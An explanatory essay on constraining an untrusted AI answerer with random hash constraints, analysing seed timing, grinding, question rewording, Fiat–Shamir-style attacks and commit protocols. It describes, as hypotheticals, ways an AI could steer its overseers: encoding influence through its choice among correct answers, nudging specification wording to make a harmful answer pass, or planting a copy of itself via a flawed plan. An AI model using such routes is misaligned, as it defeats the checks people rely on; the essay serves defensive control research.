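# Secret, public and committed randomness when a checker constrains an AI answerer

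## Why a checker adds random constraints to a question

A random constraint is a randomly chosen condition that an answer must meet in addition to being correct. A question often has many correct answers. A theorem can have many proofs, many programs can satisfy the same specification, and many protein designs can pass the same laboratory test. An AI that can find several correct answers can choose one for reasons unrelated to the question. People who question an AI they do not trust can use a random constraint to remove most of its freedom to choose.

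Four parties take part. The answerer is the untrusted AI, which supplies an answer and whatever is needed to check it. The asker writes the question and its formal specification. The checker is the people and software that test the answer and impose the random constraint, and may also be the asker. The auditor is an outsider who later verifies that everyone followed the procedure. A valid answer is any answer that passes the ordinary check, before the checker adds a random constraint.

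### Correct answers with another purpose

Checking an untrusted system's output is established practice. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes verified checkers for z3, an automated solver that other tools use to prove facts about programs. When z3 reports that a query has no solution, it must also supply a certificate, and the report counts only if the checkers accept the certificate.

A far larger case came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that one program accepted the 61.6-gigabyte export in under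 28 minutes and another in just over three. But there is no human-readable paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

The communities worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out days earlier on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They checked that Lean accepts the code, that the code does not get through by exploiting a bug in Lean, that its final theorem is the one announced, and that the formal wording of this theorem really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. All four questions concern correctness, so they would not detect whether an author had chosen one proof out of a million correct ones for some other reason. Nobody has reported that happening here.

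Some experiments suggest that a choice among acceptable outputs can carry information that inspection misses. In "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model told to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes favours cats too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) extended this to ordinary prose. Models trained on another model's faithful paraphrases took on its favourite animal, even though the paraphrases had passed strict filters for fidelity. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 to 19 percentage points and that for eagles by 11 to 13. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of copies of the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. These results are far from showing that an AI could steer a human reader through its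 choice of proof.

A checker adds random constraints to reduce the answerer's residual influence, which is the choice, measured in bits, that it still has among answers the checker would accept. If the checker would accept any of 2ʳ answers, the residual influence is r bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used a similar count for an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. Their low-bandwidth oracle must pick from a short list of permitted answers, in the extreme case just yes and no. They also warned that influence adds up. Two 5-bit answers make 10 bits together, and two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination.

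A short list of permitted answers doesn't help someone who wants a long proof. A random constraint limits the AI's choice of proof without limiting the proof's length. If the checker would accept only one proof, the AI's residual influence is zero bits, however long that proof is.

### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, later an AI alignment researcher, proposed adding random constraints in a 2010 post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle, with a filter on everything it says. The owner wants a message that satisfies conditions a program can test, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Letting through any valid proof is unsafe, because the proof might also encode a threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. A filter that reports only whether the genie succeeded, always at the same moment so that timing carries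 no message, limits the genie to one bit, but then the owner learns only that a proof exists.

Christiano pointed out that such reports can spell out a proof. The owner asks a series of genies whether they can find a proof of length 1, of length 2 and so on, then whether they can find one that begins with 0, and continues bit by bit. This takes two questions per bit, so it is very slow. Random constraints reduce the number of questions. The owner searches for the number of constraints that leaves only one qualifying proof the genie can find, and the filter then lets that whole proof through. Christiano estimated that a proof of length a trillion would take about 80 questions.

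The arithmetic is in the comments under the post. If there are N solutions and each random constraint admits half of all possible messages, k constraints leave about N/2ᵏ solutions, so one or two remain once k is near log₂ N. The answer is then close to a uniformly random solution. Another commenter described the danger as correct information that "has all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", and random constraints remove those degrees of freedom. Christiano later rejected the scheme because of the genies' incentives, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

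Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) describes a similar method but doesn't require that only one answer remain. Let S be the set of valid answers and D the subset that is dangerous because the AI optimised those answers for its own ends. A random hash function maps every possible answer to one of m values, and the checker accepts only answers that map to 0. The chance that at least one dangerous answer passes is at most |D|/m, while about |S|/m valid answers remain. If m is much larger than |D| and much smaller than |S|, the checker very probably rejects every dangerous answer, and many others remain. As m approaches |S|, about one answer remains, and Fischer's method becomes uniform sampling from the valid answers, as in Christiano's version. Fischer compares this to a quantilizer, an AI design that picks at random among its best few options instead of taking the best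 one.

Both proposals need harmful answers to be rare among valid ones, because random selection picks harmful answers at the rate they occur among valid ones. Fischer expects them to be rare because an answer that also serves a second, demanding goal must be highly optimised, and highly optimised things are rare. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that some dangers need no optimisation. For example, an AI's plan for curing cancer might store its data, and a copy of the AI, in a database that still has its default password. A great many plans would share this flaw without anyone intending it. Fischer agreed that the method suits only goals for which most satisfactory answers are safe. That limit seems right, and Christiano had already expressed the same reservation about cancer cures.

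### The hash constraint

Each answer is a string x of n bits. A hash function h maps x to k bits, and the constraint h(x) = 0 requires all k bits to be zero. A random string called the seed determines h. A survivor is a valid answer that satisfies the constraint.

The function does not have to be random in every respect. It is enough for most purposes that h comes from a pairwise independent family, which Bun (2023), in *Proof of Valiant-Vazirani, Counting*, defines as follows. For any two different inputs x and x′, and any two outputs y and y′,

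Pr[h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′] = 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵏ = 2⁻²ᵏ.

The hash of one answer therefore gives no information about the hash of another, although the hashes of three or more answers may be related. A function from a pairwise independent family can be described in far fewer bits than a completely random function, which needs a table of k·2ⁿ bits, too large to write down for answers of realistic length. Bun's example of such a family is h(x) = Ax + b, where A is a random grid of zeros and ones, b is a random string of k bits, and all arithmetic is modulo 2. Trevisan (2010), *Computational Complexity Handout 7*, presents the same function as a list of parity conditions. Each condition picks a random subset of the answer's bits and requires the number of ones among them to be even or odd, depending on a coin toss. For answers of 1,000 bits and k = 21, the seed (A and b) takes 21,021 bits, under 3 kilobytes.

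A checker could instead apply a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 to the seed and the answer together. For practical purposes, the hash outputs behave as if they were fully independent. Parity conditions are equations, which a solver can sometimes build into its search, but it cannot do this with a cryptographic hash. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), which uses hash conditions to build hard tests of AI search, explains that a model cannot work toward a particular hash value and has to try candidates one by one. This adds little work if valid answers are easy to vary, but it is impractical if each takes a week to find.

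Easy variation can also let an answerer satisfy the constraint with a harmful answer. For example, if the answer is a program and the format allows comments, an answerer with one harmful program can append different comments until the hash is zero, which takes about two million tries when k = 21. So the specification has to forbid padding, or the checker has to count every padded version as a separate valid answer when setting k.

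Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani introduced a version with random weights in 1987. The checker gives each of the n bit positions a random whole number from 1 to W. An answer's weight is the sum of the numbers at the positions where it has a 1, and the constraint is to have the lowest weight of all valid answers. Some answer always qualifies, and with probability at least 1 − n/W exactly one does. For n = 1,000 and W = 100,000, this bound is 99%. It holds however many valid answers exist, so nobody has to estimate their number. The method favors answers with few ones, which tend to be lighter, but a worse problem is that the constraint is hard to check. Anyone who holds an answer can compute its hash, but to confirm that it has the lowest weight, a checker must rule out every lighter valid answer. An answerer could therefore submit the ten-thousandth lightest without anyone noticing. Asking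 for "the shortest proof" or "the alphabetically first solution" creates the same problem. Kabanets and Watanabe (2011), in *Is the Valiant-Vazirani Isolation Lemma Improvable?*, proved that an efficient deterministic way to rewrite any problem so that only its alphabetically first solution qualifies would imply P = NP, meaning every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve.

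### A worked example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a question has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) valid answers, of which 2¹⁰ (1,024) are harmful, and that a hash has k = 21 output bits. Without a constraint, the answerer can return any valid answer, including a harmful one, so its residual influence is 20 bits.

With the constraint, each harmful answer hashes to zero with probability 2⁻²¹. The chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these probabilities, 2¹⁰ × 2⁻²¹ = 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2,048.

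The expected number of survivors, harmful or not, is 2²⁰/2²¹ = 1/2. If the hash values are fully independent, the chance of no survivor is (1 − 2⁻²¹) to the power 2²⁰, or about 61%, so most draws leave even an honest answerer with nothing to return. There is exactly one survivor about 30% of the time, and there are several about 9% of the time.

Pairwise independence gives a weaker guarantee. For a particular answer to be the only survivor, it must hash to zero and no other valid answer may do so. The first event has probability 2⁻²¹, and each of the other answers spoils it with probability 2⁻⁴². Adding this up over all the valid answers, Bun obtains a lower bound on the chance of exactly one survivor:

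|S| · (2⁻ᵏ − (|S| − 1) · 2⁻²ᵏ).

For the example, this bound is 1/2 − 1/4, or 25%. The bound peaks when the expected number of survivors is one half, so the example uses k = 21. At k = 20 the bound falls to almost zero, even though fully independent hashing would leave exactly one survivor 37% of the time. The same calculation shows that each valid answer is the lone survivor with a probability between 2⁻²² and 2⁻²¹, so none is more than about twice as likely as any other, and with full independence they are all equally likely.

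Other values of k trade these risks differently:

| Output bits k | Expected survivors | Chance that a harmful answer survives (at most) | Chance of no survivor (fully independent hashing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 1/32 | practically 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 1/256 | 2% |
| 20 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 37% |
| 21 | 1/2 | 1/2,048 | 61% |
| 24 | 1/16 | 1/16,384 | 94% |

The row for k = 15 is in the spirit of Fischer's proposal. An answer is nearly certain to exist, but the answerer keeps about 5 bits of choice, and in up to 3% of draws one of its options is harmful. Under full independence, a lone survivor is harmful with probability 1/1,024, the share of harmful answers among the valid ones, whatever the value of k. The bottom rows are therefore less safe than they look, since larger values of k mostly produce more empty draws.

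When two answers survive, the answerer can still choose between them, which gives it one bit of influence. Gwern argued that a single bit could be enough if it decided between a database with a history of insecure defaults and one without. Someone replied in the same thread, correctly it seems, that the answerer does not get to choose which bit. Chance selects the two answers, and they will seldom differ in precisely the respect that matters to the answerer. The answerer can also return nothing, and no hash removes that choice.

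### Picking among draws

The figure of 1/2,048 is for a single draw. Suppose instead that someone can look at several draws and keep the one they like, which is called grinding. Each draw misses all the harmful answers with probability 1 − 1/2,048, taking the bound as the actual chance. G independent draws all miss with probability (1 − 1/2,048)ᴳ. The chance that at least one of the G draws lets a harmful answer through is therefore

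1 − (1 − 1/2,048)ᴳ.

| Draws to pick from (G) | Chance that at least one admits a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.8% |
| 2,048 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

Drawing ten seeds does little damage, but drawing ten thousand undoes the protection. Someone with a list of the 1,024 harmful answers could test them all against 10,000 seeds with about ten million hash computations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds or minutes. The seed that the grinder keeps doesn't look suspicious, because it appears as random as the discarded ones.

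An asker who knows or can predict the seed while the question can still change has foreknowledge. Instead of varying the seed, they can keep it fixed and try different wordings of the specification until a harmful answer survives. The same formula applies if each rewording changes the answers enough to give them fresh hash values.

Someone who can write the seed themselves can guarantee that their favourite answer x* passes. With h(x) = Ax + b, they take any grid A and set b equal to Ax*. Then h(x*) = Ax* + Ax*, which is zero modulo 2, so x* satisfies a constraint that looks random.

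The protection therefore depends on where the seed comes from, and it puts four demands on it:

1. Nobody can foresee the seed until the question is fixed. The bound of 1/2,048 takes the valid and the harmful answers as given and only then draws the hash. If the question can still move after that, the bound no longer holds.
2. Nobody can choose the seed, whether by writing it or by selecting among several draws. This includes the checker, who may have preferences about the answer too.
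3. The seed serves for one question and one draw. Once people have seen it, anyone who writes a further question for the same seed has foreknowledge.
4. An auditor can recompute the seed later, derive h from it, and confirm both that the accepted answer hashes to zero and that the seed came from the agreed source. A coin toss in a closed room may be perfectly fair, but an auditor who was not there cannot rule out that someone tossed the coin again.

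## Drawing the seed before, with or after the question

Whether the seed is drawn before or after the question is final largely decides who has foreknowledge. The seed can be drawn before the question is written, be derived from the question, or be drawn once nobody can change the question. A checker can also use no seed and accept only the answer that a fixed rule picks. The examples below keep the earlier numbers: 2²⁰ valid answers, 2¹⁰ of them harmful, and k = 21.

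### A fixed rule with no seed

In 2022, two years before suggesting random hashes, Fischer proposed a fixed rule in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*. The AI must give the shortest valid answer, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. Only one answer satisfies this rule, so the AI can only choose whether to answer.

The checker then has to confirm that nothing comes earlier. Fischer would do this by binary search, first for the minimum length and then bit by bit, much like Christiano's search with genies. Christiano took a genie's failure to find a proof as a "no", but Fischer wants evidence for each "no" as well. An example can't provide this as it can for a "yes", so Fischer turns to interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by replying to random challenges.

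One such proof is the sum-check protocol. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, point out that a prover can use it to show that an answer is the alphabetically first. Say that answers have n bits and the answerer puts forward x. Let f(y) be 1 if y is a valid answer that comes before x, and 0 otherwise. "Nothing comes earlier" then means that f adds up to zero over all 2ⁿ strings y. The two parties write f as a polynomial, so that it also has values when its variables are numbers other than 0 and 1, and they calculate modulo a large prime. The protocol has four steps:

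1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which is the sum of f over every bit except the first.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0, picks a random number r₁, and asks the prover to justify the value g₁(r₁).
3. They repeat this for the second bit, with r₁ in place of the first, and so on through all n bits.
4. The verifier computes f(r₁, …, rₙ) and compares it with the last value the prover had to justify.

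A prover who starts from a false total has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so comparing them at a random point almost always reveals the difference.

With a 1,000-bit answer, the verifier has 1,000 rounds, each needing little computation. The prover has far more work, because g₁(0) alone is a sum of 2⁹⁹⁹ terms. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a prover who can solve anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. An AI that can prove a theorem may have no feasible way to show that no shorter proof exists. Fischer left open how much work the protocol would add.

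Goldwasser and colleagues call a protocol of this kind a pseudo-deterministic proof. Each question that has an answer must have one canonical answer. An honest prover gets the verifier to output it with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier outputs either that answer or nothing with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the protocol pushes both probabilities towards 1. For graph isomorphism, the problem of matching up the points of two networks so that their links coincide, a fixed number of rounds is enough, however long the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if this were also true of NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, the "polynomial hierarchy" of complexity classes would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

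Canonical answers take much less computation for some problems. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, study linear programming, or finding the best value of a linear formula under linear limits. Each such problem has a "dual" problem, and a dual solution with the same value proves that no better solution exists. They perturb the original problem slightly to single out one optimal solution, so that a dual solution also certifies it as the canonical one. With d variables and limits, verification takes about d² steps, against about d²·³⁷ for the fastest solver they cite. In another of their examples, finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, the verifier needs about n¹·⁵ steps and the prover about n². These methods depend on short proofs that no earlier solution exists, which are seldom available in searches for long mathematical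 proofs or for programs.

Goemans and colleagues also suggest canonical answers as a defence against rigged cryptography. An authority that picks a prime number for everyone to use might choose one with a secret weakness. Requiring it to prove that its prime is the canonical one prevents this, but only if the authority did not also write the problem. Whoever writes the question can work out which answer the rule will pick for each possible wording. If the rule picks the shortest proof, for example, the result depends on the language the proof is written in. An asker can make a favourite proof the shortest with one edit, by adding a lemma that contains most of it to the specification's library.

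Always choosing the shortest valid answer is risky even when nobody steers the choice. Only one valid answer in 1,024 is harmful in the running example, but a fixed rule does not pick at random, so that fraction is not the chance that the shortest answer is harmful. The shortest program that meets a specification will probably lack every safety check that the asker forgot to demand.

### A seed published before the question

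A checker could publish one random seed in January and apply it to every question written that year. Everyone could see that the checker did not tailor the seed to a question, but askers would know the seed in advance and could design their questions around it.

The hashing bound, |D|/2ᵏ, holds only if the set D of harmful answers does not depend on the seed. An asker who already knows the seed can look for a string x* that hashes to zero and then write a question to which x* is a valid answer. The probability that x* hashes to zero is then 1 instead of 2⁻ᵏ. So although any given question is safe under nearly all seeds, no seed is safe for all questions if askers may write whatever they like.

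A less blatant case is an answerer that helped to write the specification. Suppose it can steer the asker among 1,000 wordings that all mean the same. That takes very little freedom, since ten either-or choices about names and the order of arguments already give 1,024 combinations. Suppose also that each wording changes the text of the valid answers, as it would if a program had to use the function names in the specification. Every wording then gives the answers fresh hash values. By the grinding formula, the chance that at least one wording lets a harmful answer through is

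1 − (1 − 1/2,048)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

compared with 0.05% for a single wording. To find that wording, the answerer tests 1,024 harmful answers under 1,000 wordings, about a million hash computations. The asker sees an ordinary specification and a seed that nobody has touched.

The answerer gains influence even if every harmful answer fails the check. An average of 0.5 answers pass per wording, so the answerer can choose among about 500 passing answers across all the wordings. That choice gives it about 9 bits of residual influence, compared with 20 bits without the constraint.

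Rewording the question achieves nothing if the text of the valid answers stays the same. If the answer is a single whole number in a prescribed format, the same numbers hash to zero however the asker phrases the question. A rigid answer format therefore helps, though it cannot stop an asker who changes the question itself.

The checker could try to compensate with a larger k. Guarding against 1,000 wordings takes about ten more bits, and k = 31 brings the chance that a harmful answer survives under any of them back to roughly 1/2,100. But the expected number of survivors under any one wording is then 1/2,048, so an honest answerer almost never has anything to return. The checker needs 2ᵏ to be much larger than W·|D|, where W is the number of wordings someone can steer among, and no larger than about |S|. No k meets both conditions in the running example. If valid answers outnumbered harmful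 ones by a factor of 2⁴⁰, the checker could add the ten bits, although thirty either-or choices already give more than a billion wordings.

Cryptographers face the same problem with single-message proofs. These usually need a public reference string, which the prover and the verifier both know before the proof is sent. Fischlin and Rohrbach set out the two standards of security in *Single-to-Multi-Theorem Transformations for Non-Interactive Statistical Zero-Knowledge*. Under non-adaptive soundness, a cheating prover has to pick a false statement before seeing the string. Under adaptive soundness, the prover sees the string first and can then look for a false statement that has a convincing proof.

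A toy example shows how much adaptive and non-adaptive security can differ. In it, the verifier accepts without proof the one statement identical to an n-bit reference string. A prover who chooses a false statement before seeing the string succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. One who sees the string first can submit it as the statement, and succeeds whenever that statement is false. A seed published before the question needs adaptive security, but the hashing bound gives only non-adaptive security.

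The stronger standard was hard for cryptographers to reach. Waters and Wu, in *Adaptively-Sound Succinct Arguments for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, start from an older system of very short proofs. To show that the older system is secure, cryptographers plant a hard puzzle at the false statement, so they need to know which statement the cheat will choose. They could guess, but a guess at an n-bit statement is right with probability only 1/2ⁿ, and compensating for that makes the proofs at least n bits long, so they are no longer short. A checker who raises k to cover every wording incurs a similar overhead. Waters and Wu avoid it by attaching two puzzles to each statement and letting the honest prover solve only one. This makes proofs of false statements hard to find, but it would not help against harmful answers, which are valid and which the answerer may already have.

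Hash flooding attacks exploit the same order of events in ordinary software. A hash table stores each item in a slot that a hash function assigns, and it is fast because few items share a slot. Many programming languages once used fixed, published hash functions, so an attacker could prepare inputs that all landed in the same slot. The program then had to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which for 100,000 items means about five billion comparisons. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described such attacks in 2003, and in 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that the attacks worked against web servers running PHP, Java, Python and other languages. Python and Ruby now mix a random key into the hash function, and each program draws its key when it starts. The key still exists before the inputs arrive, so this repair works only while attackers do not know it.

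### A seed computed from the question

A checker can also obtain the seed by applying a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 to the complete question (its text, the formal specification and k). Since nobody draws the seed, nobody can be accused of redrawing it. An auditor needs only the question to recompute the seed. The seed also does not exist until the question is worded, which seems to rule out knowing it in advance.

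Deriving the seed from the question does not prevent this, because whoever writes the question can compute the seed of every draft. This is worse in one respect than publishing the seed in advance, where rewording the question helped only if it changed the text of the valid answers. Here an extra comma is enough, because it changes the hash function. Twenty optional commas give about a million drafts. Someone who would accept any of the 1,024 harmful answers needs about 2,048 drafts on average, while someone who wants one particular answer needs about two million.

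An answerer cannot do any of this if it first sees the question in its final form. The method is therefore reasonable when the answerer had no part in the wording and everyone trusts the asker, but it is a poor choice when an AI also drafts the formal specification or when the auditor has reason to doubt the asker.

The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, has the same structure. In many interactive proofs, the prover first sends a message that commits it to certain values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover responds. The challenge has to be unpredictable because a prover who knows it in advance can often adjust the first message and cheat, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025). Fiat and Shamir removed the verifier from the exchange by computing the challenge as a hash of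 the first message, so a prover who changes that message to suit the challenge gets a different challenge.

Döttling and Mour (2020) note in *On The Black-Box Complexity of Correlation Intractability* that a cheating prover can still discard an unlucky run and try again. Fiat–Shamir tolerates this because its designers can make the chance of success per attempt as small as they like. If each attempt works with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, then 2⁵⁰ attempts succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁷⁸. But with a random constraint that is expected to leave about one survivor, the chance per draft is about |D|/|S|, or 1/1,024 in the example. The checker cannot make it much lower without also removing the answers that an honest answerer would return.

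So much for trying again and again. In 2025 three cryptographers found an attack that needs only one attempt. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a widely studied protocol for proving that a computation produced a given output. The prover describes the computation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. Suppose the circuit has two outputs. The verifier does not compare them one at a time with the outputs that the prover claims. It takes the straight line through the claimed outputs, placed at positions 0 and 1, and tests the line's value at a challenge point r. Under Fiat–Shamir, r is the hash of a short digest of the circuit, the claimed outputs and a commitment to the prover's input. The attack goes like this:

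1. The attackers build a circuit that contains a copy of the hash function. The circuit reads a digest as its input, computes a number γ by applying the hash to that digest, the outputs (0, 0) and the commitment, and outputs γ and γ − 1.
2. The two outputs always differ by one, so they can never both be zero. The prover nevertheless claims (0, 0).
3. As the input, the prover supplies the circuit's own digest. The circuit then computes exactly the hash that determines the challenge, so γ = r.
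4. The line through the true outputs has the value γ − X at position X, and the line through the claimed outputs is zero everywhere. They cross at X = γ, the one point that the verifier tests. From there on the prover has a true claim to defend and can follow the protocol honestly.

The attack works for any choice of hash function. Building the challenge into the circuit would change the circuit and hence the challenge, so the attacker supplies the digest as an input instead. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that, for any circuit and any false output they chose, they could write a second circuit that computes the same function but passes the check with that output. Two equivalent descriptions of a computation can therefore differ in whether a cheat can exploit them, so it is risky to let an untrusted party choose between them.

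A similar trick should work against a random constraint when the seed is a hash of the question. A specification in a general-purpose language can reproduce its own text and so compute its own seed. It could then compute a header that every answer must include, chosen so that x* with this header hashes to zero. A reader would notice this in a one-page specification, but might miss it in a large imported library. If the seed were published in advance, the author could copy it into the specification.

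Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the 2025 result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations were still highly contrived. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has since extended the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the statement, including variants of two published systems, Spartan and Aurora. The attack needs an adversary who controls the program, much like an answerer that writes the specification. Fenzi also proves that the flaw can be repaired by computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. A checker who uses a script to produce formal specifications should likewise hash the finished specification, although this does not protect against rewording.

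Simply leaving values out of the hash has done more damage in practice. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik broke six proof systems whose developers had left out some of the claimed values. The challenge did not depend on those values, so an attacker could compute it first and then solve for values that passed the final check. In the simplest case, this meant solving one linear equation. A forger could "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers fixed the systems between October 2025 and March 2026. A seed would have the same weakness if the hash covered the text of a question but left out k or a library, because the question's author could learn the seed first and then adjust whatever the hash left out.

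### A seed drawn after the freeze

The remaining order is to fix everything that determines which answers count as valid, and only then to draw the seed, as the hashing bound assumes. Nobody has to know which answers are harmful, as long as nobody can change the set afterwards. The checker has to freeze more than the wording of the question:

1. The question and its formal specification, down to the last character, with the exact version of every library. Specifications in Lean usually import Mathlib, which its contributors change many times a day.
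2. The answer format, including the encoding, the maximum length, and the rules on comments and padding. Each of these changes the bits that go into the hash.
3. The ordinary check, including the software version and the limits on time and memory. A proof that takes 70 minutes to check is valid under a two-hour limit and invalid under a one-hour limit.
4. The number k, the family of hash functions, and the method of turning a seed into h.
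5. The source of the seed and the time of the draw, so that nobody can choose between two values later.
6. What happens if no answer survives.

The specification and the checking software must not depend on anything that can change later, such as the date, a web page or the seed. If they do, the set of valid answers can change even though the text stays the same.

An auditor also needs evidence that the six items were frozen before the seed was drawn. If an asker publishes a question and a seed together, the auditor cannot tell which came first. The checker can publish a SHA-256 digest of all six items before the draw. Anyone who later receives the items can recompute the digest and confirm that they are unchanged.

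k should be fixed before anyone sees the seed, because whoever chooses it afterwards can influence which answers pass. Suppose the checker computes 24 hash bits and uses the first k of them. Every answer that passes at k = 21 then also passes at k = 15. Someone who may choose any k from 15 to 24 after seeing the seed can admit a harmful answer whenever one passes at k = 15, and the bound on the probability of that is 1/32 instead of the 1/2,048 for k fixed at 21. They can also raise k to try to eliminate a passing answer they dislike, because each further bit eliminates it with probability one half.

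Late amendments cause more trouble because there is often a good reason for them. Suppose someone finds a mistake in the specification after the draw. If the asker corrects it and keeps the seed, they will have written the corrected question knowing the seed, as in the January case.

How much harm this does depends on the correction. An amendment that only excludes answers, such as a new speed requirement for a program, cannot create a harmful survivor, because every answer that survives the amended question also survived the original. The bound of 1/2,048 therefore still holds. But whoever proposes the amendment can use it to choose among survivors. At k = 18 there are about four, and a well-chosen requirement can eliminate all but one, which gives the proposer two bits of choice. An amendment that admits new answers, or changes how people must write them, is more dangerous, because the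 proposer can compute the new hash values beforehand and try variants until x* passes.

Since many corrections do both, the simplest safe policy is to discard the seed after any amendment, freeze everything again and draw a new seed. But this lets anyone who can declare a mistake after seeing the seed get another draw, so the checker has to count each new seed as an additional draw.

With a late seed, the answerer does learn h before it answers, because it needs h to look for a survivor. Even if it has prepared thousands of valid answers in advance, this does no harm, because the draw then selects among them at random. The table shows who can have foreknowledge under each order or, for a fixed rule, who can foresee the answer it will pick.

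| Order of events | Answerer | Asker | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no seed | Yes, if it helps write the question and can work out the canonical answer | Yes, if able to work out the canonical answer | Yes, if able to work out the canonical answer and to influence the question or the answer format |
| Seed published before the question | Yes, if it helps write the question | Yes | Yes, if the checker can still change the format, the ordinary check or k |
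| Seed hashed from the question | Yes, if it helps write the question, by testing drafts | Yes, by testing drafts | Yes, if the checker can edit anything that goes into the hash or that the hash leaves out |
| Seed drawn after the freeze | No | No, if the asker cannot predict or influence the draw | No, if the checker cannot predict or influence the draw |
| Seed kept after a later amendment | Yes, if it suggests the amendment | Yes | Yes, if the checker can propose or approve amendments |

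## Keeping the seed secret from the answerer

The answerer must not know the seed before the freeze. Hiding it for longer as a precaution, so that the answerer never sees the constraint, usually makes the constraint useless.

### What the answerer has to know

In the running example, k = 21. An answerer that does not know the seed cannot tell which of its valid answers are survivors, so each one it submits passes with probability 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million. Sending a thousand answers raises its chance of success only to about one in 2,100. An answerer that knows the seed can test all 2²⁰ (about a million) valid answers itself and submit a survivor if there is one, which gives it a 39% chance of success. Without the seed, it would have to send all of them to have the same chance.

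Secrecy helps when a good answer would pass the test whether or not its author knew the test. If the task is to write a program that sorts lists, the checker can run the program on secret lists, which a correct program will sort but one that only recognises the published examples will not. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of secrecy in 191 tasks where AI models try to break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. The model submits an attack program, while a separate controller holds the secret keys. The benchmark then runs the program again with fresh randomness, so memorising one key does not help.

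An answerer can't satisfy an unknown random constraint by making its answer better. A checker can still use secret tests for correctness alongside an open constraint that limits the answerer's choice. The secret tests are part of the ordinary check, so the checker has to fix them at the freeze too. Each pass or fail the checker reports gives the answerer up to one bit of information about those tests.

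### Committing to a list before the draw

An obvious way to keep the seed hidden while the answerer works is to have the answerer first commit to a list of valid answers by publishing a value that fixes the list. A seed the answerer does not know then picks one entry.

The weakness is that the answerer writes the list. It has 1,024 harmful answers in the running example, so a list of 1,024 entries can consist of nothing else. Longer lists force it to include harmless answers:

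| Required length of list | Largest possible harmful share | Time to check every entry, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% | 17 hours |
| 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 1/16 | 11 days |
| 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 1/128 | 3 months |
| 2¹⁹ (524,288) | 1/512 | 1 year |
| 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 1/1,024 | 2 years |

The checker cannot save time by checking only the entry that the seed picks. If it doesn't check that the entries differ, the answerer can list one harmful answer half a million times. If it checks that they differ but doesn't test whether each is valid, the answerer can list its 1,024 harmful answers and fill the remaining places with junk. The seed would then pick a harmful answer only once in 512 draws, but the checker would reject the junk picked in the other draws, so every answer it accepted would be harmful.

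*On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2016) gives a protocol that makes the list much shorter by hashing first. The checker sends a random hash function with t output bits and a random target y. The answerer returns K different valid answers that hash to y, and the checker picks one of them at random.

With t = 10, about 1,024 of the valid answers hash to the target, and on average one of them is harmful. Suppose the checker demands K = 512. If j harmful answers hash to the target, the pick is harmful with probability at most j/512. Since j averages 1, the overall chance is at most

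|D| / (K · 2ᵗ) = 2¹⁰ / (2⁹ · 2¹⁰) = 1/512.

This gives the same protection as the list of 2¹⁹ entries, but the checker can test 512 answers in under nine hours. Goldreich and Leshkowitz's bound implies that an honest answerer that can find all the valid answers will find fewer than 512 with the right hash in at most one draw in 256. It must still go through about half of all valid answers to find 512 with the right hash, unless it can build the hash into its search.

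Nothing in this protocol stays secret. The checker announces the hash function and the target, receives the list, and only then draws the pick. If the answerer could predict that the pick would be entry 137, it would need only one harmful answer that hashes to the target. Under fully independent hashing, it has at least one such answer about 63% of the time.

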